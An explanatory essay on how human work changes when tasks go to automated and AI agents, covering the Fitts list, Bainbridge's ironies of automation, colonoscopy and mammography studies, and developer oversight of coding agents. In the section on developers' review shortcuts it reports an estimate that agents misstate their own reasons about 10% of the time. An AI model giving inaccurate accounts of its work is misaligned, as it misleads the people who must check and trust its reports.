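# How human work changes when tasks are handed to automated agents

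## Jobs as sets of tasks, and what it means to give one to an agent

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people and machines work together, and the division of labour between them is one of its oldest subjects. Autopilots took over much of the flying in airliners, and linked databases took over much of the paperwork in insurance offices. Companies now give customer enquiries and programming work to software that runs on language models. Such machines usually take over part of a job and leave the rest to the people who held it, and the remaining work tends to change too. Researchers have studied how it changes, and how much of the change a designer can foresee, since the 1950s.

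A work system, such as a hospital ward or a company's help desk, is the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together produce a result. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable start, end and product, such as answering one customer's question. A role is the set of tasks that one person or post holds, together with the authority to decide or carry out certain actions and responsibility for how they turn out. People have divided jobs into tasks in this way for about a century. *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* (Attewell, Huey and colleagues, 1995) describes how Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" split factory and office jobs into the narrowest possible repetitive tasks to increase speed.

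Crowston and Bolici, in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, argue that a whole job is too broad a unit for judging the effects of a new technology, because most workers do several kinds of task and a machine may suit only some of them. Their running example is the computer user support specialist. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists sixteen tasks for this job. The list begins with answering users' questions, overseeing the daily performance of the systems, and reading manuals and running diagnostics to track down faults.

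Suppose one specialist spends twelve hours of a forty-hour week answering routine questions about passwords and printers, five finding out from users exactly what has gone wrong, twelve diagnosing and fixing unusual faults, six monitoring systems, and five installing equipment. These hours are invented for illustration.

An agent is a machine that carries out a task by choosing and taking its own steps, and an AI agent is one that runs on a language model. Function allocation is the design decision about which work goes to people and which to machines, such as whether the help desk should give the routine questions to an agent.

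### The Fitts list

The best-known aid to function allocation comes from a plan for research on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Fitts and his colleagues held that any decision to build equipment depends on the answer to "What should men do and what should machines do?" They sketched four possible futures for the air traffic controller, ranging from no human operators to people doing most of the critical work with better displays and computers. They then compared people with the machines of their day, ability by ability, in eleven statements.

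| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
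| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

This is the Fitts list. Some later writers call it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

The table circulated much more widely than the chapter around it, where Fitts and his co-authors carefully qualified their comparisons. They wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, described the comparisons as a starting point, and named cost, training and the upkeep of skills as further things to weigh. They also concluded that people make poor monitors and that machines should therefore monitor people, contrary to common opinion at the time.

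The Fitts list suits designing a system one function at a time. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes how engineering psychologists typically work backward from a system's goal to the conditions it must satisfy, then predict whether a machine or a person would perform each function more reliably and economically. A designer who applies the Fitts list to the help desk can go through the specialist's weekly tasks in the same way. Routine questions are repetitive, so they go to the machine. Unusual faults need improvisation and judgement, so they stay with the person. Monitoring the systems requires quick responses to signals at any hour, so it probably goes to the machine too. The designer assigns each task separately and never has to consider how the tasks relate to one another.

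### The objection that automation changes the work itself

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected this procedure. They criticized the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work as it was, which Nadine Sarter and colleagues had called the "substitution myth" in 1997. Dekker and Woods argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An accurate tally of who does what can therefore miss most of what changed. They also denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a list could record. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines work well together.

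A tally can miss connections between tasks, as the help desk shows. Crowston and Bolici point out that a specialist who handles problem reports may notice that a system has changed because the kinds of problem change. If the answering is fully automated, the specialist loses that source of information and has to find another way to monitor the systems. The Fitts list would not have shown this connection to the designer, because it compares abilities. The official job description would not have shown it either, because O*NET does not record which tasks depend on which.

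Much of the evidence for the objection comes from transport. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty* from the crew's point of view. They observed that companies often introduce automation because it promises quantitative improvements (less error, less workload, more efficiency), but that it then changes work and safety qualitatively. A retrospective study of one accident can show that this happens, but it provides little evidence of how often.

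*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combined surveys of pilots, incident reports, conversations with airline staff and simulator studies. Woods and Sarter found that new cockpit automation consistently required pilots to have new knowledge, as their role shifted towards manager and anomaly handler. Training managers said they didn't have enough time to teach the new systems, though people in the industry seemed to expect that investing in automation would reduce training costs.

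### What a list is still good for

De Winter and Dodou (2011) give the fullest defence of the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a rough scientific theory about which functions end up automated. They think it gets the main regularity right, which is that people automate the functions a machine performs better than a person, and that there is little sense in automating the rest. The list is also easy to understand and gives a definite answer. They object that theories about people and machines as team-mates are hard to prove wrong and do not settle whether an engineer should automate a given function.

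More elaborate allocation methods have a different weakness. They tend to apply to very few situations. De Winter and Dodou describe one that calculates how long to delay messages to a car driver from the driver's age, the speed and the curvature of the road. The method is precise, but they doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, repeat the complaint about untestable theories more sharply and warn that systems thinking can end up relating everything to everything.

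Some of this is persuasive. It is fair to ask critics of the list what a designer should do in practice, and "make them get along" offers little guidance. But De Winter and Dodou also report limits to their defence. They note that Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". They grant that the list does not model how automation changes human work, but add, correctly, that the 1951 report foresaw several of the problems that critics now hold against it.

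The entries also go out of date. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 2,948 people online and 249 engineering students. Respondents judged that machines now surpass people in detection, perception and long-term memory, which Fitts had assigned to people. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, but of the abilities Fitts assigned to people, respondents still favoured humans only in improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement. De Winter and Dodou had already noted in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers.

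Once its entries are up to date, such a list is a usable first screen. A designer can use it to rule out tasks that a machine couldn't do well enough to be worth considering, but learning that a machine could do a task settles much less. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations that looked remarkably similar forty years ago. Both spent their days on records and calculations, and both seemed likely to become obsolete once computers arrived. Screening their tasks would have given much the same result for both, yet the two occupations went on to change in different ways.

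*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) proposes that organisations still ask which tasks should go to people and which to machines, but that they decide this openly and early, for the whole work system, and with the people who will use the result. This requires predicting what other changes an allocation will cause, and analysts have developed several methods for doing so.

### Four things that can happen to a task

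Suppose the help desk gives the routine questions to an AI agent. A task in the specialist's week may then be deleted, meaning no person does it any longer. It may be altered, so that the specialist still does it but with different information or at a different level of difficulty. It may also move to another person. Other tasks are added because the agent creates a need for them. The hours below are again invented.

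| Task | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 12 | 0 | Deleted |
| Drawing out what has gone wrong | 5 | 1 | Moved, mostly to the users, who must now describe the fault in writing |
| Diagnosing and fixing unusual faults | 12 | 13 | Altered: cases arrive after the agent has tried and failed |
| Watching the systems | 6 | 8 | Altered: routine questions no longer give early warning |
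| Installing equipment | 5 | 5 | None |
| Writing and correcting the agent's instructions | 0 | 3 | Added |
| Checking a sample of the agent's answers | 0 | 4 | Added |
| Total | 40 | 34 | |

A manager who relied on the substitution assumption would subtract twelve hours from forty and expect the specialist to work twenty-eight hours a week. The specialist actually works thirty-four. If users spend a total of four extra hours describing faults in writing, the work system as a whole saves two hours. A real help desk might do much better than this, or worse, but the manager's forecast would still be wrong in the rows that nobody set out to automate. The hours also don't capture the whole difference, because thirteen hours of only awkward cases are harder than twelve hours that include some easy ones.

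Added tasks can be elaborate. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a 1996 study of operating theatres that had acquired new monitors for patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to do set-up work that no designer had assigned to anyone. Before every procedure, they had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors, assign channels to a particular window and call up that window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen.

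A person's job can also grow when other people's tasks move into it. In the insurance offices that Attewell and colleagues describe, a claim once went from the examiners to accounts payable, the cheque writers and then bookkeeping, and each department expected to keep it for about a week. Linked databases made that division of labour obsolete. In firms that took orders for goods, one clerk could now check a customer's credit, look up the stock, have the warehouse ship the goods and answer the customer's questions by phone.

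Deletion can work the other way and leave the operator with what Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

### Tools that wait and agents that carry on

How much of this happens depends on what sort of machine takes the task. Crowston and Bolici divide an information task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A searchable database of known faults helps the specialist with the analysis. It is a tool that the specialist operates step by step, typing a query, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

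An agent goes through all four stages and then starts again from the result. For example, it reads a request, looks up the account and tries a password reset. When the reset fails, it finds that the account is locked, unlocks it, writes to the user and closes the case. No person gives it an instruction between the first step and the last.

The work left to people changes a lot when they use an agent instead of a tool. Someone operating a tool directs and checks it while using it, so neither activity takes separate time. With an agent, directing and checking become separate tasks. The specialist has to delegate the task, giving the agent the instructions and limits it needs. While the agent works, someone may have to supervise it, following its progress and stepping in when necessary. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the result is correct and fit for use. When the agent gets stuck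 or goes wrong, a person has to take over a case whose earlier steps they did not choose and may not have seen.

Pilots met this difficulty well before office workers did. Woods and Sarter studied "automation surprises", in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. They found the risk greatest when the automation acts without the crew having just told it to, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays.

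The autoflight systems of the 1990s followed fixed logic and AI agents do not, so the rate of surprises in cockpits is a poor guide to the rate in offices. But acting without immediate direction is part of what makes a machine an agent. And because an AI agent can choose among far more kinds of steps than an autopilot can, its users will probably find it harder to predict what it will do.

The difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree, and designers can change where a system falls. If the help desk's agent must ask permission before it changes any account, the specialist spends the day approving one step after another, much as if operating a slow tool. If the same software can act alone, the specialist arrives in the morning to find closed cases, some of which may have been handled incorrectly.

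## What else goes when a task is deleted, and what is left

When the help desk's agent resets a password, the user gets a working account, just as if the specialist had done it. But resetting passwords also gave the specialist several things that no job description lists, and these disappear with the task.

When a task is deleted, people also lose the practice it gave them. A specialist who unlocks twenty accounts a week knows the account system's menus and error messages by heart, and uses that knowledge when a harder fault turns up in the same system. After a year without unlocking accounts, the same person has to relearn a half-remembered system while a user waits.

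Routine work also keeps people up to date. Crowston and Bolici's specialist, for example, noticed changes in the systems because the problem reports changed. Much of this knowledge is short-lived, such as the fact that email has been slow since Tuesday or that the accounts department has just received new laptops. People pick up such facts while doing something else and would rarely think to ask for them.

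People also notice mistakes while doing a task. If a misprinted instruction on the company's website sends users to the help desk, a specialist will probably get tired of the question and have the page corrected. An agent could answer it correctly three hundred times without anyone learning the cause. Some experimental evidence suggests that doing a task helps people notice when it goes wrong. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automation.

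Easy cases can also provide a rest. Ten minutes of password resets is undemanding work after an hour on a corrupted database, but when an agent handles the routine questions, the next case is likely to be another hard one. Small problems give people reasons to talk to each other, too. A specialist who rings the network team twice a week about minor problems knows whom to ring when the whole network fails.

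Workers lose the rest and conversations that came with a task on the day the agent starts, and their knowledge of the current situation is out of date within days. Their skill probably fades over months or years, so a short trial of an agent could easily miss the loss.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained in 1983 how such losses combine when a person has to step back in. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control things like temperature and pressure, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, and they leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. The operator still has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over.

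Bainbridge first considered what happens when an operator has to take over from automation. When experienced operators change the temperature of a process, they make as few adjustments as possible, and the temperature moves smoothly and quickly to the new value. Inexperienced operators make it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has spent years watching an automated process may control it like a beginner. The extra corrections add to the workload, and the operator can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last action. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual treatment, so the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average.

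Bainbridge thought the knowledge needed to diagnose the fault also depends on use. People most readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They will mostly forget theory taught in a classroom without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An employer that stops hiring juniors for routine work runs a similar risk.

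Even a skilled operator has to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage. It consists of the predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process, and it takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly must act on very little information.

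Monitoring is harder than it looks, because people can't watch for rare events for long. Designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault. If a controller compensates for a slow leak, the readings stay normal and the operator doesn't find out until the controller can no longer keep up.

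Bainbridge objects to having operators approve the decisions of computers that are used because they decide better than people do. An operator can't check these decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. That judgement is a poor basis for approval if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This led her to ask how much skill matters to the people who have it. A job that consists only of monitoring is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to develop the abilities that responsibility requires.

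Her paper is an argument with few measurements, and it does not estimate how much skill operators lose or how quickly. She recognised that the strength of her argument also depends on how quickly a failure must be handled. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the automation should stop it. A person can take over if the process can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

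Most help desk cases can wait. A specialist who takes over a failed password reset can read the case history and call the user before doing anything, so not having followed the case adds only a few minutes. An agent that is halfway through wrongly changing hundreds of accounts is more like Bainbridge's plant, because the specialist has to step in quickly, with little time to work out what has happened.

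To keep operators' skills from fading, she proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies as well. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get practice anyway, so the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

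Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. They cite research on developers who oversee coding agents and become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. They also worry that people who use agents for work they have never learned to do may never acquire the skill to take over. This is a position paper, and part of its evidence is developers' own accounts of their work. It makes a reasonable case that Bainbridge's mechanism operates in offices, but its evidence can't show how strongly.

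### The arithmetic of the remaining cases

Bainbridge remarked that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. This is partly due to changes in skill and fatigue, and partly because difficult tasks make up a larger share of the work that remains.

Suppose a customer service team receives 100 cases. Seventy are easy and take 5 minutes each, and thirty are hard and take 20 minutes each. The team has 950 minutes of work, an average of 9.5 minutes per case. An agent then takes over 60 of the easy cases, leaving the team with 10 easy cases and all 30 hard ones. The team now handles 60% fewer cases, but its work has fallen by only 32%, to 650 minutes, and the average case takes 16.25 minutes.

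The share of work saved is the share of cases the agent takes, multiplied by the average length of those cases relative to the average for all cases. Here that is 60% × 5 ÷ 9.5, or about 32%. Volume and work fall by the same percentage only if the agent's cases are of average length.

| | Before | Agent takes 60 easy cases | Agent takes 15 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left for people | 100 | 40 | 85 |
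| Minutes of work left | 950 | 650 | 650 |
| Average minutes per case | 9.5 | 16.25 | 7.6 |
| Hard cases as a share of those left | 30% | 75% | 18% |

An agent that took just 15 hard cases would save the same 300 minutes and leave people with an easier mix. The cases an agent completes reliably aren't necessarily the ones people finish fastest, so a designer has to measure both the agent's reliability and people's time on each kind of case.

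A manager who considers only the 60% fall in volume can make serious mistakes. Cutting a team of ten by the same proportion, to four, would give each remaining person 71% more work than before. Judging people by cases closed per hour would be unfair, because the figure would fall from 6.3 to 3.7 even if everyone worked as fast as before.

Even the 32% saving depends on nothing else changing. If the agent attempts all 100 cases and passes on the 40 that it can't finish, someone has to read what it did and undo any wrong steps. Spending three minutes on this for each of those 40 cases would reduce the saving to 19%, and spending seven and a half would eliminate it. Loss of practice could also eliminate the saving. If the hard cases took 30 minutes instead of 20, the team would be back at 950 minutes, even with the agent still handling 60% of the cases.

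A customer service department can test this on its own records if it logs handling times by type of case before and after the agent starts. The overall average would be misleading because it rises even when nobody has slowed down.

### Colonoscopy without AI, after working with it

Medical researchers have directly measured how people's unaided work changes after a machine has helped with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the lining of the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The task is altered rather than deleted, because the doctor still performs the whole examination but can leave part of the searching to the machine.

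Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

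Some other results are harder to interpret. On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unaided rate before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. In unaided examinations, they found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after the tool arrived (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

This was an observational study that compared one period with another, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients in the second period also differed somewhat in sex and in their reasons for referral. The largest falls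 came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a lower one even when nothing else has changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier caseload may have left the doctors rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

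The remedy depends on whether skill or habit has changed, a distinction discussed in letters to the journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors whose AI reliably marks polyps may practise spotting them less and attend more to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They regard this as harmless so long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

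In a letter printed alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov expressed more concern. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI assisted them, and inferred that the doctors were waiting for the AI's marks to appear instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their own study was hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

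*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later prospective trial, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure depends on the doctor's own estimate of size, which makes it less reliable than the adenoma detection rate.

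| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's results differed significantly from those before they started, so there was no clear sign that anyone had lost skill or learned anything lasting. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian figures are consistent with a modest loss, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. The result for the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations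 in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would still be in the same situation as the Polish doctors, and would have to work unaided whenever the system failed.

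A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up over three years. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that the AI's marks may distract doctors with trivial growths. The adenoma detection rate would not reveal such a shift, because an examination that finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one that finds a large adenoma.

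Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. That seems right. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't let us reliably predict how far that performance will fall.

### A second reading that radiologists could do without

In Swedish breast screening, researchers removed a large part of the radiologists' reading and found no loss of accuracy. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double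 reading. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Polish study.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which use interval cancers to show whether screening with AI had missed others. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

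| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval extends to 18% higher. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or assessed overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers detected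 could be harmless in this way.

The 44% fall in workload is a count of readings. The readings removed were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which are probably among the quickest, so the saving in time was likely smaller than 44%. Ambiguous cases also seem to have become a larger share of the remaining work. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, radiologists held consensus meetings to discuss ambiguous mammograms at almost the same rate in both groups, 3.8% and 3.7%. If these are percentages of examinations, there was about one meeting for every 55 readings under double reading and one for every 30 with AI.

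Reading may also be a small part of the job. In Norway, screen-reading took up about 9% of breast radiologists' working days in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. A reduction as large as Sweden's would free at most about 4% of their time.

This deletion probably worked in large part because it removed only a repeat reading. A radiologist still read every mammogram and saw ordinary images as well as suspicious ones, so practice continued, though there was less of it. The help desk's agent, by contrast, removes the easy cases from the specialist's work altogether. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so their separate effects are unknown.

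The second reading had served as a check on the first, and the researchers replaced that check. The single reader could see the software's marks, and two people still read the mammograms with the highest risk scores. No one had to take over a half-finished task. The radiologist judged the whole image from the beginning, and no process kept running in the meantime, so working storage and speed of reaction mattered little.

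The researchers could also find out about mistakes. A missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, and they waited two years to count such cases. A help desk has to look for the cases its agent closed wrongly, because the users affected may simply give up.

Another trial suggests that accuracy might hold even if more of the task were deleted. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI left cancer detection at least as good, at 1.04 times the standard rate. AI alone reached 0.98 times that rate, which also met the trial's standard for being no worse. But a programme that relied on AI alone would remove both radiologists' readings. Its radiologists would see only the women the software had recalled, and they would gradually lose the daily practice with normal mammograms they would need if the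 software failed. Detection rates from the programme's first year would show very little of this loss.

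## New work: instructing the agent and checking its output

When the help desk gave its routine questions to an agent, the specialist began spending three hours a week writing and correcting the agent's instructions and four hours checking its answers. To see what this work involves, suppose the specialist also decides to give an AI agent a monthly report on recurring faults, which takes 60 minutes to write by hand.

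The specialist first has to state the goal. "Write the monthly fault report" is enough for a reminder in their own calendar, but they have to tell the agent that the head of IT uses the report to decide which equipment to replace. The agent also needs context, such as where the case records are and that someone imported one week's records twice. Then the specialist sets limits. The agent may read the case database but not change it, and it must leave out users' names.

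None of this was separate work before, because the specialist already knew it. Some of it may be impossible to write down. Weiss (2026) argues in *Human-AI Collaboration* that instructions never capture all of an expert's tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. The specialist might recognise a suspicious total on sight but be unable to explain beforehand what would make one suspicious.

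The agent then proposes a plan to count the faults by category. The specialist sees that the head of IT needs them counted by model of device, and changes one line of the plan. If the specialist had noticed this only in the finished report, the work would have had to start again. When the report arrives, the specialist checks that the totals match the database, that the conclusions follow from them and that nothing is missing. If something is wrong, the specialist can correct it by hand, tell the agent what to change, or write the report without the agent.

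### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers were among the first to delegate work in this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of the developers used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 did so daily. The researchers found four forms of oversight work.

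*A priori control* comes before any particular task. The developer decides how much the agent may do alone and writes standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. One participant constantly revised a file of such instructions and considered it their most important asset, while another kept the default settings.

*Co-planning* means working out with the agent how to do a particular task. Participants drafted plans with it, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.

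*Real-time monitoring* means supervising the agent while it works. Participants rarely did this.

*Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the finished output. Participants talked about this form more than any other.

Counting only the hours spent on checking would therefore miss a good deal of the new work, because developers do some of it before the agent has produced anything. Participants also didn't always know in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved.

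Reviewing the agent's code was also difficult. One participant spent quite a while working out the code just to change something like a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts of the program too.

How closely participants checked the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

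Participants also used shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Some treated passed tests as proof the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or looked only at the names and inputs of the functions it had written. Participants tended to trust the agent when they worked in an unfamiliar area. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the results agreed.

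Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is reasonable because agents can produce so much code. But some shortcuts are much safer than others. Passed tests at least show that the program ran correctly in the tested cases. Reading the plan or the summary helps only if the agent did what they describe, and one participant estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest, because the person is least able to recognise a mistake there.

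The sample was narrow. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. Agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The interviews are good evidence that these forms of work exist, but not of how many hours each takes.

### A second account, from watching developers work

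In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers for about 40 minutes each as they used agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agents. The researchers used the results to revise an older framework by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which describes how people direct automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots.

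| Sheridan's stage | What developers do with coding agents |
|---|---|
| Plan: decide the goal and the approach | *Plan*: write both in ordinary language, in enough detail for the agent to start work |
| Teach: translate the plan into commands | *Teach*: send corrections later, since the plan already serves as the first instruction |
| Monitor: observe the system and judge its progress | *Monitor* the agent, or *Wait* and do something else; then *Review* the finished work |
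| Intervene: revise the commands or take control | Return to *Teach*, or make a *Manual Fix* |
| Learn: use the experience in later planning | *Update Assets*: record lessons in files that the agent will use next time |

The framework largely matches the interviews on planning and review. It adds waiting, during which some developers started another agent on a different task and one watched YouTube. It also covers what developers did when they found a problem in review. They either prompted the agent again or fixed the problem themselves, then reviewed the result, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

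Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 1,114 relevant excerpts, of which 366 concerned reviewing, 230 updating assets, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring. These figures don't measure working time, and the researchers had selected the threads with the most talk of supervision. The 19 developers had also seen Sheridan's stages before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work.

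Many of the Reddit users planned more so that they would have less to check. They told the agent what to build and what not to build, named the files it could change, and defined in one line what would count as finished. Some turned repeated corrections into permanent instructions, and one kept a file of every mistake the agent made. Park and colleagues did not test whether any of this reduced the total work, and they list it as a question for later studies.

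### When delegation saves time

Delegation saves a person time only if

instructing + checking + (share redone × time to redo) < time to do the task by hand.

Here are two invented cases for the specialist's 60-minute report. Redoing the report takes 40 minutes rather than 60 because the specialist can keep part of the agent's draft.

| | Reliable agent, easy to check | Unreliable agent, hard to check |
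|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Checking | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Share redone × time to redo | 0.25 × 40 = 10 minutes | 0.6 × 40 = 24 minutes |
| Total | 38 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Compared with 60 minutes by hand | 22 minutes saved | 7 minutes lost |

Neither change alone would have eliminated the saving. The total would be 53 minutes with 35 minutes of checking and a quarter of reports redone, and 52 minutes with 20 minutes of checking and 60% redone. In practice, checking time and the share of reports redone probably rise together, because people check more carefully when they expect mistakes.

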